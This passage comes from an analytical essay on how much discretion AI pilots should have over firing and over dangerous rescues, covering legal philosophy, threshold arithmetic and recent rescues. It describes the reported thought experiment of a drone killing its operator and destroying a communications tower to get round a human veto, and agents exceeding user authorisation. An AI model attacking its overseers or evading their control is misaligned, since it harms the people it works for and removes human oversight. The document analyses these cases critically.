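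Slowing down has drawbacks too. After the second shootdown, the Air Force let Patriot batteries fire only with its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for asking permission to be practical, and that the order effectively took the Patriot out of the fight. Iraq happened not to fire any more missiles that the batteries needed to stop.

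## Discretion to fire or hold fire

After the second Patriot shootdown, the US Air Force withdrew the crews' authority to fire on their own judgement. Anyone who arms an AI pilot has to decide how much of that authority to give the software. The decision is rarely all or nothing, because even a narrow order leaves some choices open. If a fighter pilot tells an uncrewed wingman to shoot down a particular aircraft, the software may still choose when to fire, from what angle, and what level of confidence to require in the target's identity.

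### Weak and strong discretion

In *The Model of Rules* (1967), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, which exists only because something surrounds it. Officials have discretion within limits that an authority has set, and what "discretion" means depends on what those limits leave open.

One of Dworkin's examples is a sergeant choosing men for a patrol. If his lieutenant tells him to take the five most experienced, the order contains a standard, but he needs judgement to apply it because experience has no exact measure. Dworkin calls this weak discretion. He uses the same term when nobody can overturn an official's decision, such as a baseball umpire's ruling on whether the runner reached the base before the ball. If the lieutenant tells the sergeant to take any five men he likes, the sergeant has strong discretion, since the order gives him no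 standard. Even then, he would be wrong to choose carelessly or out of spite.

Rules of engagement that let a pilot fire on an aircraft showing "hostile intent" give weak discretion. The pilot has to judge whether a fast, silent approach counts, but the rule specifies what to look for. A pilot whose orders permit an attack on either of two enemy bombers, without ranking them, has strong discretion over which to attack. The choice to spare a lawful target often involves strong discretion too, because the law of war permits force against such targets but does not require it, as Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) point out in *Programmed to Obey*. A pilot also has something like the umpire's final say, since nobody can reverse the decision once the missile has hit.

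Dworkin was arguing against Hart, who thought judges must make a fresh choice when a case falls outside the settled meaning of a rule. Dworkin replied that legal principles still bind the judge in such cases. Judges have to weigh these principles against one another, but Dworkin thought this took only weak discretion.

The dispute affects what a test of an AI pilot could measure. Suppose the test includes the ejected airman who crouches by a wood and talks on his radio. If Dworkin is right, the law already contains an answer, though the examiners may miss it. If Hart is right, there may be no answer until somebody with authority chooses one, and the test would measure only how closely the software's answers match the examiners'.

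### What an order leaves to the software

Dworkin compares discretion to the hole in a doughnut, and the parameters that a pilot sets for a collaborative combat aircraft are the ring around it. An order to fire immediately at one designated aircraft leaves the software almost no discretion. An order to fire at that aircraft when the shot is good gives it weak discretion over timing. If the pilot approves attacks on any fast jet inside a block of sky for ten minutes, the software also chooses which jets to attack and in what order. Its discretion over those choices is strong unless the pilot has ranked the targets.

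Training can hide who is exercising the discretion. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) examines the data that developers use to train chatbots, in which people called annotators read two answers and mark the better one. Annotators are supposed to apply principles such as accuracy or respect for privacy. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) sums up the three possible situations: all the relevant principles favour one answer, at least two of them conflict, or none of them settles the matter. Buyl and colleagues found that conflict and indecision were common, and that annotators often went against principles that clearly agreed. The chatbots in the study, which newer models have since replaced, had significantly different priorities from people.

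The data came from chatbot safety, so the rates are weak evidence about combat. But an air force that trained software on scenes marked "attack" or "hold fire" would be using the same method. Whenever protecting a friendly aircraft conflicted with identifying a contact, the person marking the scene would decide which mattered more. The software might then learn a different ranking from the one that person used, and no written order would record either ranking.

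### A threshold is already a choice

Software that fires only at confirmed targets still has weak discretion, because confirmation is a matter of degree. People set the threshold in Arkin's ethical governor, but even if they fix it at 0.9, the software has to estimate how certain each identification is. That estimate depends on how much weight it gives a missing radio reply against a flight path that looks like an airliner's. Two networks trained on the same data could put the same contact at 0.88 and 0.92, and only the second would fire.

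If the software also sets the threshold, it has much more discretion. Designers might want this so that the aircraft could fire with less certainty when a missile could reach it within seconds. But the software would then be choosing how many mistaken attacks to risk. A commander who orders the software to be "reasonably certain" has left that choice to it, even if the order sounds like a restriction.

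Software that holds fire and consults a person in difficult cases still has to decide which cases are difficult. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, a talk to a UN meeting of experts, Lieblich (2016) pointed out that recognising a situation as complex itself requires discretion.

Lieblich, an Israeli law professor, objects more broadly that autonomous weapons break a rule of administrative law. The rule requires officials to consider each case and forbids them to bind themselves in advance, but programmers settle what an autonomous weapon will do before anyone knows the facts. Lieblich applies the rule to war because modern wars often pit a powerful state against an armed group in a place where no government can protect the civilians. He argues that the attacking state then has power over individuals, much as a government department does, and should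 accept some of the same duties.

Supporters of the weapons reply that programmers and commanders exercise the discretion beforehand. Lieblich answers that he objects to exactly this. He adds that a commander who cannot predict what the weapon will do has not considered the case, and that a weapon predictable in every detail would be too crude to obey the law of war. Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, conclude that the weapons are unlawful.

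Lieblich cites an English case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, that only partly supports his argument. Officials had a policy of refusing grants for items costing less than £25 each. The House of Lords allowed the policy, provided the officials would listen to anyone with something new to say. By analogy, an AI pilot could follow a firm policy as long as it, or somebody supervising it, could respond to a fact the policy had overlooked.

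Soldiers don't weigh every case afresh either. According to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, an order gives people a reason not to act on their own view of what would be best. A gunner who shells the coordinates on his order sheet exercises very little discretion, and nobody thinks this alone makes the shelling unlawful. But he must stop if he learns that the coordinates are those of a hospital. Lieblich's argument is a convincing case for requiring that something be able to cancel an attack up to the last moment, but a weaker one for requiring a new judgement behind every shot.

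He applies the argument even in a desert or over the open sea, where only combatants may be present, because somebody still has to determine whether a combatant is hors de combat. This is difficult to judge when a man is in a parachute, but rarely when an aircraft is still firing.

### How sure is sure enough

A simple calculation shows what the threshold depends on. Let *p* be the probability that a contact is hostile, B the loss that the shot averts if it is, and H the harm that the shot does if it is not. Firing does more good than harm on average only when

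*p* × B > (1 − *p*) × H, or equivalently *p* > H / (H + B)

The Patriot crews' calculation had the same form, with B at 1,000 and H at 10. Now suppose, in invented units, that losing a fighter and its crew counts as 10, that losing an uncrewed aircraft counts as 1, and that the contact is a friendly fighter if it is not hostile.

| Who is at risk if the contact is hostile | B | H | Certainty needed to fire |
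|---|---|---|---|
| A crewed fighter | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| An uncrewed aircraft on its own | 1 | 10 | 0.91 |
| An uncrewed aircraft and the crewed fighter it escorts | 11 | 10 | 0.48 |

The first two rows illustrate with numbers Arkin's claim that a robot can risk holding fire because it does not need to protect itself. If there is a 70 per cent chance that the contact is hostile, the crewed fighter should fire and the lone uncrewed aircraft should not. The difference comes from having no crew to protect, not from how well the software reasons. A frightened person steering the same empty aircraft from the ground would have the same reason to wait.

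The advantage grows if waiting brings better information. Suppose the chance of a hostile contact is again 70 per cent, and another 30 seconds would identify it for certain but give a hostile aircraft an even chance of shooting first. For the crewed fighter, the expected loss is 3 units from firing now (0.3 × 10) and 3.5 from waiting (0.7 × 0.5 × 10), so firing is slightly better. For the uncrewed aircraft, the expected loss from firing now is still 3, but from waiting it is only 0.35. The uncrewed aircraft could also fly closer to look, a risk few commanders would ask a crew to take.

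If H is 1,000 for an airliner, the crewed fighter needs a certainty of 0.990 that the contact is hostile before firing, and the uncrewed one needs 0.999. Even a one-in-ten chance that a non-hostile contact is an airliner rather than a friendly fighter raises the average H to 109 and the thresholds to about 0.92 and 0.99. A human pilot who fired at an even chance that the contact was hostile would therefore be reckless wherever airliners fly.

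Thresholds this high are useful only if the software's probabilities are accurate. If the software assigns 0.95 to contacts that turn out to be hostile only 80 per cent of the time, a threshold of 0.91 will let through shots it was meant to stop. Engineers can check the probabilities by comparing them with what the contacts turned out to be. But to distinguish 0.99 from 0.999, they would need thousands of realistic cases, including enemies trying to look harmless.

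The formula also cannot establish that a shot is lawful. It treats the loss of one's own crew and the deaths of strangers as interchangeable, and if B and H were equal, an even chance would be enough to justify firing. The duty to verify a target applies even when the formula favours a shot. The formula is more useful for identifying lawful shots that would still be a bad idea.

Lieblich reaches a similar conclusion without any arithmetic. He thinks it unreasonable to let machines kill merely to preserve themselves, because this would amount to a right to kill in defence of property. He makes an exception if destroying the machine would also cost the life of a person it was sent to save, since the machine would then be defending that person. This rule is too strict for war when the target is certainly an enemy combatant, because an attacker may lawfully kill combatants whether or not anyone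 is in immediate danger. It makes much more sense for a contact whose identity is in doubt.

### When the extra restraint disappears

The last row of the table describes the job air forces intend for uncrewed wingmen. An uncrewed aircraft escorting a crewed fighter has to weigh the possible loss of the fighter's crew as well as its own loss, so it needs slightly less certainty before firing than the crewed fighter would need on its own. If it is protecting a city from what may be a missile, it is in the same position as a Patriot battery, and a 1 per cent chance that the object is a missile may seem enough to justify firing. The case for extra restraint applies mostly to uncrewed aircraft that fly alone or well ahead of everyone else.

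The right threshold can also change during a flight. If the crewed fighter turns for home and the wingman stays behind, the threshold should rise from 0.48 to 0.91 within moments. Either the pilot or the software has to change it. Automatic adjustment would probably be safer than relying on a busy pilot to remember, but it would give the software a lot of discretion, because the software would have to judge who was in danger.

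Commanders may also choose not to use the margin. They set the value of a lost aircraft at 1, and that value will rise if aircraft become scarce. An air force down to its last few might count each one as 5, which lowers the threshold to 0.67. Losing an aircraft today may leave a crew without an escort tomorrow, and a commander could reasonably include that in B. An enemy who learned that the wingmen held fire in doubtful cases would try to create doubt, for instance by flying along airline routes.

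Finally, commanders may send uncrewed aircraft on dangerous missions far more often, because no crew is at risk. Suppose crewed fighters meet 100 doubtful contacts in a campaign and wrongly shoot at five of them, an error rate of 5 per cent. If uncrewed aircraft meet 400 such contacts with an error rate of 2 per cent, they wrongly shoot at eight. More people in the other aircraft would then die, even though each encounter is safer for them.

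### More time and a higher standard of care

Davit Khachatryan, an international lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025) that uncrewed wingmen could also change what the law requires of the human pilot. The legal duty to take precautions in attack depends on what is feasible and what information is reasonably available at the time. A pilot dodging missiles may have only a few seconds to compare sensor readings, and the law takes this into account.

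If a wingman flies ahead, draws the enemy's fire and sends back better information, the pilot behind it may no longer need to dodge. Software can also take over navigation and watch for threats. The pilot then has time to check for civilians, reconsider the direction of the attack or break it off. Khachatryan calls the result an accountability paradox. The law requires checks once they become feasible, so an error that was once excusable may now look like negligence.

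Suppose a pilot has four seconds to decide whether a column of lorries belongs to an enemy unit, and fires on what turns out to be an aid convoy. If the same pilot had 40 seconds to spare and a wingman overhead, they could have asked the wingman to look from a different angle, and a lawyer reviewing the strike would want to know why they didn't.

The reasoning seems to apply to the uncrewed aircraft also. Commanders who send an aircraft that can safely circle or fly closer can hardly claim they had no feasible way to check the target. If the reasoning does apply, the law supports much of the restraint that follows from the arithmetic, though through the duty to verify rather than a numerical threshold.

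The argument's weak point is its assumption that pilots would gain the extra time. A pilot supervising several wingmen has more to watch, and jamming or false signals may corrupt what the wingmen report. Khachatryan expects such failures and also warns that pilots may trust the software too readily. He wants air forces to prove the benefit in trials with jamming, decoys and civilian traffic. Some trials should include deliberate misclassifications, to see whether the pilot notices. An air force might also use the extra seconds to attack more targets. Its pilots would still have to meet the higher legal standard, but civilians would be no safer unless somebody enforced it.

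### Whether software stays within its authority

All of this assumes an AI pilot stays inside the limits people set for it. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, seemed to describe one that had not. He told a conference in London about a simulated drone trained to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator making the final go/no-go decision. The drone had learned that destroying the sites was the preferred outcome, so it killed the operator who kept refusing permission. When its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

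No such simulation took place. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) reported that Hamilton later said he "misspoke" and had been describing a thought experiment. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) added that the idea came from outside the military, and found no evidence that the events had happened. Hamilton still maintained that the outcome was plausible and that nobody needed to run the experiment to see this.

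The outcome of the thought experiment depends on how the designers score the drone's actions. Suppose the drone earns 10 points for each site it destroys, and the operator forbids attacks on four sites out of ten. The drone earns 60 points if it obeys, but 100 if it first silences the operator and then destroys all ten sites. A penalty of 1,000 points for killing the operator would make that option score worse than obedience, but the drone could still earn 100 points by destroying the communications tower to block the operator's orders.

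Now suppose the drone earns points only for attacking sites that the operator has explicitly approved. If it destroyed the tower, it would get no approvals and no points. Destroying the tower helps the drone only if the score rewards unapproved attacks, or if the drone may treat silence as permission. Designers therefore have a good reason to make an aircraft get explicit approval before it attacks, rather than let it attack unless the operator objects, at least if it was trained to maximize a score.

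The drone would also have to discover that it could attack the operator or the tower. Reinforcement learning can find only actions that the simulator allows, so a dogfight simulator with no operator or tower cannot teach software to attack them. The AlphaDogfight winner's head-on gun attacks are a milder but real example of software learning from an incomplete score.

Evidence that AI systems exceed their authority is much stronger outside aviation. According to a September 2026 Reuters report published by CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, developers found that year that advanced AI agents sometimes went beyond what users had authorised, and OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model partly because it continued tasks without asking permission.

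Software that flies an aircraft is only partly like such agents. OpenAI intended GPT-6.1 Astra for office and programming work, in which an agent can use outside tools and services that its user never mentioned. Flight software has a fixed set of outputs, such as turning, climbing or requesting a missile release, and it cannot look for new ones on the internet. Engineers can also fit the weapon with a separate lock that opens only on an authenticated human command.

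The pressures on developers are more alike. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in an interview that developers have to balance staying within scope against "laziness", a tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult (Mint, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*). An aircraft that turned back at every doubtful reading would be useless too, so its developers will also want to reward persistence.

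The resemblance becomes closer if a language model directs the flight software. A pilot might tell the model to "keep that road clear" and mean only that it should watch for armed vehicles. The model would have to turn those words into tasks, and it could interpret them too broadly without disobeying any order. A lock on the weapon would limit the damage if a person had to approve each target, but much less so if the pilot had already approved a whole class of targets.

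Software updates create a further problem, because an aircraft that stayed within its limits before may exceed them after retraining. Khachatryan recommends a new legal review and operational tests after each major update, and a guaranteed limit on how long a human override can take under jamming. Testers could cut the link during simulated attacks and count how often the software fired without approval or continued an attack that the operator had tried to cancel. Public accounts of the flight tests don't include these figures.

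## Discretion over a dangerous rescue

Setting a firing threshold means weighing the danger of waiting against the harm of shooting the wrong aircraft. Deciding whether to attempt a rescue is different because the people most likely to die are often the rescuers. Nobody has reported an AI pilot making that decision, so the best evidence about what it involves comes from rescues that people ordered and flew.

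### Two airmen in Iran

On 3 April 2026, in the fifth week of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, a missile brought down a US F-15E over the south-west of the country. The pilot and the weapons systems officer, who sits behind the pilot, ejected and landed miles apart. Iran offered about $60,000 for information leading to their capture, according to Air Force Times.

Within hours, 21 aircraft flew into Iran in daylight, and a rescue helicopter picked up the pilot under heavy fire. Iranian gunners damaged one of the A-10 attack jets protecting the helicopters so badly that its pilot ejected over friendly territory. The weapons systems officer, injured and bleeding, climbed into the mountains and hid in a crevice. On the night of 4 April, a second force of 155 aircraft, many of them decoys, went in for him. Two transport planes sank into soft ground at a makeshift landing site,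 so the Americans blew them up and left in other aircraft.

No American died. American aircraft bombed roads and convoys to keep Iranian forces away from the second airman, but the American accounts give no figure for Iranian deaths.

The accounts disagree on several details. The official Pentagon report *Trump, Hegseth, Caine laud successful rescue of downed Airmen in Iran* (Olay, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump saying that nobody was injured in the first rescue. According to AFP's *'Incredibly dangerous'* (2026), General Dan Caine said at the same press conference that the crew of one helicopter had minor injuries. Caine is more likely to be right, because he identified who was hurt and had no reason to invent the injuries. SOF News' *2nd F-15E Aviator Recovered* (2026), which its editor updated as reports came in, lists one helicopter hit in its summary and two in its timeline.

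AFP's figure of more than 170 aircraft covers both rescues, which is consistent with 21 in the first and 155 in the second. But Trump's breakdown of the second force (four bombers, 64 fighters, 48 tankers and 13 rescue aircraft) adds up to only 129. AFP valued the lost aircraft at over $250 million, while *We'll Bring You Home* (Cox and Losey, 2026) puts the total loss at $300 million or more.

Trump ordered the rescues. He called the decision hard and risky, since many people could have died to save two, and explained it by saying that the US military leaves no American behind. He also said some of his military advisers "preferred not doing it". The success of the rescues does not prove those advisers wrong. If the Iranians had shot down a transport full of troops, the same decision would probably have looked reckless.

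Trump's order also left a lot undecided. Kim Campbell, a retired A-10 pilot, told Air Force Times that the lead A-10 pilot typically assesses the scene and makes the final decision to attempt the pickup. That pilot has discretion over the lives of the helicopter crews and faces the same guns they do.

### Gordon and Shughart

On 3 October 1993, Somali fighters in Mogadishu shot down a US Black Hawk helicopter with four men aboard. Master Sergeant Gary Gordon and Sergeant First Class Randy Shughart, two snipers circling in another helicopter, asked to land and protect the survivors. Their commanders refused twice because no ground troops were close enough to help, then agreed the third time. The two men pulled the crew from the wreck and defended them until ammunition ran short and a crowd killed both snipers.

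Only the pilot, Michael Durant, survived, and his captors held him for 11 days. Gordon and Shughart posthumously received the Medal of Honor, the highest American award for bravery.

### Counting expected deaths

An AI pilot, or software advising a commander, would need some way to compare the survivor's prospects with the danger to the rescuers. The simplest way is to count expected deaths. Suppose a rescue attempt raises one survivor's chance of coming home by 0.6, and 20 rescuers go. If each faces a risk of death *r*, the expected deaths among them exceed the gain when

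20 × *r* > 0.6, or equivalently *r* > 0.03

So the attempt loses more lives than it saves, on average, once each rescuer faces more than a 3 per cent risk of death. If there were two survivors in the same place, and the attempt raised each one's chance of survival by as much as it would for one alone, the limit would be 6 per cent.

The same method can compare a rescue now with a rescue later, the choice the helicopter pilot faces at the start of this report. The table adds a third option, sending an uncrewed aircraft, which is less likely to succeed. All the figures are invented.

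| Option | Gain in survivor's chance | Rescuers | Risk to each | Expected deaths | Gain minus deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go back now | 0.6 | 20 | 5% | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Wait for escorts and darkness | 0.4 | 40 | 0.5% | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Send an uncrewed aircraft now | 0.3 | 0 | none | 0 | +0.3 |

On these numbers, the uncrewed aircraft is the best choice even though it is the least likely to bring the survivor home. But if the escorts could cut the risk to 0.1 per cent, waiting would be better, with a score of +0.36. A pilot who has just come under fire could easily misjudge the risk by that much, and software would have very few similar rescues to learn from.

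The calculation also treats failing to come home as equivalent to death, although many prisoners survive. Someone has to decide how bad captivity is compared with death before the software can calculate the limit for each rescuer. Suppose that only 0.2 of the 0.6 gain comes from preventing death and the rest from preventing long captivity. If captivity is a third as bad as dying, the gain is worth about 0.33 of a life, and the limit falls from 3 to about 1.7 per cent.

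An average can also hide how the risk is distributed. If all 20 rescuers ride in one helicopter, a 3 per cent risk to each may mean a 3 per cent chance that all of them die. A commander might reasonably fear this more than 20 separate risks of 3 per cent.

### The promise, the volunteers and the captive

Few people would say that Gordon and Shughart acted wrongly, even though expected deaths alone would have counted against going. If each had an 80 per cent chance of dying, the expected number of deaths was 1.6, and they saved one life. But they knew the danger and chose to face it, and the calculation leaves that out. Its result would be the same if an officer had ordered them out of the helicopter.

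The volunteers' consent made it permissible to expose them to a risk that would have been hard to justify imposing on anyone else. Their commanders were still entitled to refuse, because volunteers are hard to replace and others may have to go in after them.

Another omission is the promise air forces make to their aircrew that rescuers will come. Campbell said that knowing this "allows us to do our job and do it well". Every pilot benefits from the promise on every mission, including the great majority who never eject. The benefit also depends on commanders not recalculating the promise's value each time. If an AI system abandoned a pilot whenever the expected deaths were slightly too high, others would soon learn that the promise held only when the expected deaths were low enough.

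The promise has practical limits. Cox and Losey describe doubts about whether rescue helicopters could reach crews across the Pacific in a war with China. The US Air Force cut its planned purchase of new rescue helicopters from 113 to 85 in 2023, although Congress then paid for more. A promise to make every reasonable effort still has some value to a pilot, but someone has to decide which efforts are reasonable.

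A captive may also be valuable to the enemy. Scott O'Grady, an American pilot who evaded capture in Bosnia in 1995, told Cox and Losey that downed aircrew become political pawns. Brandon Losacker, a retired rescue officer, thinks the whole Iran campaign might have gone differently if Iran had captured the F-15E crew.

This is a reason to attempt a rescue that will probably succeed, but it can also be a reason against one that will probably fail. In Mogadishu, pictures of soldiers' bodies in the streets shocked Americans, and Cox and Losey write that Gordon and Shughart, the rescuers, were among the dead shown. American forces left Somalia about five months later.

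Commanders could add weights to the formula for the promise, the volunteers' consent and the captive's political value, as Omand proposes for attacks. Consent works poorly as a weight, however, because it changes who may decide to risk a death without making that death any less of a loss.

### The duty to search, enemies included

The promise covers a country's own forces, but Articles 12 and 15 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949 also protect the enemy's wounded. Article 15, which Rego (2026) quotes in *An Ethical Consideration of Medical Drones in Wartime*, requires the parties to a conflict to "take all possible measures to search for and collect the wounded and sick". Article 12 forbids them to deliberately leave the wounded without medical care.

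The Second Geneva Convention sets out a similar duty at sea after each engagement and extends it to the shipwrecked, defined to include people who come down in the water from an aircraft. If an enemy pilot is floating in a life jacket, the side that shot him down must therefore take whatever measures are possible to find and collect him.

The word "possible" leaves room for judgement, and militaries have usually treated serious danger to the rescuers as a reason to wait. Rego describes an officer who thinks saving one wounded enemy is not worth risking the lives of four medics. Uncrewed vehicles weaken that excuse. Ukraine has used ground drones costing about $35,000 to recover wounded soldiers, so the officer may instead have to decide whether an enemy's life is worth the possible loss of a drone and a small risk of revealing a position.

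Rego thinks armed forces should plan and budget for this duty. It could still conflict with other duties. The only available drone might be needed for an army's own wounded, and a short-range drone puts its operator near the front. But it would be hard to argue that sending an empty vehicle was impossible just because it cost money.

An AI pilot could help with a rescue even though a fighter cannot pick anyone up. After shooting down an aircraft over the sea, it could record where the parachute landed and report the position to ships from either side of the conflict. That would take very little discretion, and a programmer could make it a fixed rule.

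Rego would give legal protection only to drones that are marked as medical and used for nothing else. An armed wingman that stopped fighting for ten minutes to guide a rescue boat would not qualify, so the enemy could lawfully shoot it down.

### An empty boat in the Gulf of Oman

In June 2026 the US military used an uncrewed boat to recover two downed aviators from the sea. Their Army Apache helicopter had come down off Oman at about 3:30 a.m. local time on 9 June. Trump said that Iran had shot it down. The boat, a 24-foot Navy Corsair, reached the two crew members, carried them to another part of the sea, and waited while a helicopter hoisted them up. CENTCOM's *U.S. Army Crew Safely Rescued After Helicopter Lost at Sea* (2026) reported a time to rescue of about two hours.

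DefenseScoop's *Autonomous Corsair maritime drone rescues US military pilots after crash near Oman* called the boat autonomous, and its manufacturer, Saronic, says it can identify and follow targets on its own. But *Drone rescue highlights US Navy's autonomous push* (Beattie, 2026) reports that military officials said an operator was piloting it remotely. Both descriptions can be true, because a boat that can steer itself can also be piloted by a person.

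The public evidence about who decided what is fairly clear:

| Task | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Deciding to attempt a rescue | People; two American commands led the effort |
| Choosing the Corsair | People, because it was close and suitable |
| Finding the crew | The boat's sensors, possibly with automatic detection |
| Steering | A remote operator, possibly with help from software |
| Getting aboard | The two aviators themselves |
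| Moving them to the helicopter | The boat, on a route that people presumably chose |

TWZ's *This Is The Corsair Drone Boat That Plucked The Downed Apache Crew* and MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026) both quote a Central Command spokesman on why the boat was chosen. ABC News' *Unmanned drone boat rescues 2 US crew members* (2026) reported that the boat located the two aviators, who then boarded it. TWZ explained that automatic detection would have helped with the search, but nobody has confirmed that it did. The rescue is therefore good evidence that an uncrewed vehicle can bring people back, but it provides no evidence that software can decide whether to attempt a rescue.

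The rescue also took some luck. Bryan Clark, a naval analyst at the Hudson Institute, told Beattie that such boats are mainly for surveillance and not necessarily equipped for rescue. Nothing in the accounts suggests that the Corsair could have lifted an unconscious man from the water.

### When nobody has to risk their life

Bradley Strawser, one of the philosophers behind the right-reasons argument, had earlier defended using uncrewed aircraft. In *Moral Predators* (2010), he proposed a principle of unnecessary risk. Under this principle, a commander who orders someone to achieve a good goal must not, other things being equal, expose that person to potentially lethal risk unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. The method must also be just and must not make the world worse.

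Strawser was defending remotely piloted aircraft and did not think the principle justified machines that choose whom to kill. But it applies easily to the Apache crew's rescue. If the boat could bring them back as well as a helicopter could, sending a helicopter to the crash site would have endangered its crew unnecessarily.

Strawser's principle gives less guidance when the safer method is less likely to save the survivor. Suppose again that an uncrewed aircraft would raise the survivor's chance by 0.3 and a crewed helicopter by 0.6, with 20 people each facing a 1 per cent risk of death. Sending the helicopter would lead to 0.2 expected deaths among them, for a net gain of 0.4 lives, compared with 0.3 for the uncrewed aircraft. Because the added risk gives the survivor a better chance than the safer method can, the principle permits the commander to send the crew but does not require it.

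If no rescuer is in danger, the commander does not have to weigh the survivor's life against the rescuers' lives or ask for volunteers. This would have removed most of the reason to hesitate in Iran or Mogadishu. An uncrewed aircraft could also fly in for a closer look first, as it could with a doubtful radar contact. In Iran, it could have helped check whether the airman had his own emergency beacon, which intelligence staff worked to confirm because an enemy could have used it as bait.

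However, a rescue attempt usually carries some risk for the survivor. Serbian forces shot down the pilot David Goldfein in 1999, and he recalled that they did not know exactly where he was until his rescuers arrived. An uncrewed aircraft that came too early and failed might reveal a survivor's hiding place and leave him worse off than if it had never come.

**Whom to rescue first.** The two airmen in Iran landed miles apart, and the first force collected the one it could find. If an uncrewed aircraft has only one seat, or enough fuel for one landing, something has to determine whom it rescues. The choice might be between a badly wounded man who may die anyway and a healthy one whom a patrol is about to capture. *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* describes ATRACT, a British project to build a drone that finds injured soldiers with thermal and ordinary cameras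 and collects data on their vital signs. Better sensors would help, but even perfect data on both men's condition would not settle whether capture or a worse wound should count for more.

**When to give up.** O'Grady hid in Bosnia for six days. His wingman had not seen a parachute, and some American forces began to doubt that O'Grady was alive. He had switched off his radio so that it would not reveal his position to soldiers who came within six feet.

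Software that treats silence as a sign of death could get such a case badly wrong. Suppose it starts with an even chance that the pilot is alive. If it assumes that a living pilot would stay silent 80 per cent of the time, silence lowers the estimate only to 44 per cent. If it assumes 10 per cent, the estimate falls to 9 per cent and the software may call off the search. These numbers are invented too, but the two estimates differ only because of an assumption about how frightened people behave. An uncrewed aircraft could keep searching after a crew would have stopped, but another survivor may need it by then.

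An AI pilot with discretion over a rescue would have to decide whom to endanger near the survivor. Air Force Times cites a report that Reaper drones fired on Iranian forces closing in on the weapons systems officer. Civilians who wanted the reward were also looking for him. A man walking up the hillside might have been a militia member, a bounty hunter or a shepherd, and even a bounty hunter is not obviously a lawful target if he only intends to report what he sees. The duties of distinction and precaution apply to attacks made during a rescue as they do to any other attack. Taking the rescuers out of danger removes one common reason for firing early, which is to protect the helicopter, but the wish to protect the survivor remains.

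Uncrewed wingmen could make this problem acute. Suppose an enemy shoots down a fighter whose pilot was directing an uncrewed aircraft, and the pilot ejects. The uncrewed aircraft could circle and relay the pilot's position, go home, or fly low over approaching vehicles to frighten them. Under current US Air Force policy it could not fire without a human's approval, and the nearest person with a radio may be the ejected pilot, who would be a poor judge of whether the vehicles were hostile. A sensible default would be for the aircraft to stay as long as its fuel allowed, report what it saw, and leave the decision about weapons to someone else.

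**Evacuation without a medic.** An uncrewed vehicle has no one on board to stop bleeding or keep an airway open. In *Rethinking Casualty Evacuation*, Manzo and Walz consider uncrewed evacuation ethically acceptable when the benefits of fast, safe transport outweigh the lack of care on the way and the risk of enemy interference. This is a sensible test, but whoever applies it still has the hard task of weighing those benefits against those risks.

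Suppose a wounded soldier has a 30 per cent chance of dying if he waits six hours for a crewed helicopter. If flying out alone on a drone now would cut that to 15 per cent, he should go. But if he can't breathe without help, his chance of dying on the drone might be 60 per cent. The decision depends on a diagnosis, and there may be nobody present to make it. Manzo and Walz suggest that troops discuss such evacuations before they deploy. One reason to do so is that a wounded soldier may be unconscious, and he could have said in advance what he would accept.

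### A robot that could not choose

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014) describes one of the few robots that have made a physical rescue decision. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, built it with his colleagues Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu. The robot was small enough to hold in one hand and moved around an arena with a marked area that represented a hole. Other small robots acted as people walking towards it without noticing.

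About twice a second, the rescue robot simulated some thirty possible next moves and predicted what each would do to itself and to the "person". The researchers illustrated the method with a scale on which a fall into the hole scored 10, a collision scored 4, and safety scored 0. If the robot stayed put, it scored 0 and the person scored 10, but if it drove into the person's path, both scored 4.

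The robot had to choose the move that was safest for the person, and could consider its own safety only if every move left the person equally safe. In this case it accepted a collision. This is a much stronger commitment to rescue than any army asks of its soldiers.

The robot reliably moved to intercept when one person was in danger. Winfield and his colleagues then sent two towards the hole at once and ran 33 trials. The robot saved neither in 14 of them, and in the rest it usually saved one and occasionally both.

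This happened because the robot made a new choice at every step and had no memory of the last one. As it moved towards one person, small changes in the predictions could make the other look more urgent, so it turned back, and both fell in while it changed direction. A programmer could fix this by making the robot commit to its first choice unless the case for switching became much stronger. But a rescue aircraft committed to reaching one airman should probably turn if it learns that he has already reached friendly lines, and somebody has to decide how strong that evidence must be.

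The experiment is weak evidence about combat. The robot got everyone's position from a tracking system, it was not under fire, and the "people" could not wave or run. Still, the experiment shows that a clear and generous rule can fail because of its timing. Tests with a single person would not have revealed the problem. Winfield later called the robot an "ethical zombie" because it had no choice but to follow its program.

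### Matching software to a medic

DARPA has studied harder choices between casualties in a programme called In the Moment. It focuses on battlefield triage, or deciding which patients to help first, in cases where experts disagree. The programme investigates whether people are more willing to delegate decisions to software that shares their priorities (DARPA, *In the Moment*). Turek (2024), DARPA's programme manager, defined trust as that willingness to delegate.

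Researchers measure medics' priorities by giving them a set of dilemmas, then set the software to match. In the version by Kitware, one of the contractors, a language model scores each option against the chosen priorities, and a separate statistical model uses the scores to recommend an option. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) presents this separation as a way to make the reasoning easier to follow.

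McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report the most recent results. They measured four priorities:

- merit focus, or how far someone favours patients who were not to blame for what happened
- affiliation focus, or how far someone favours their own unit
- personal safety, or how far someone protects themselves during triage
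- search or stay, or how far someone looks for more casualties instead of treating those already found

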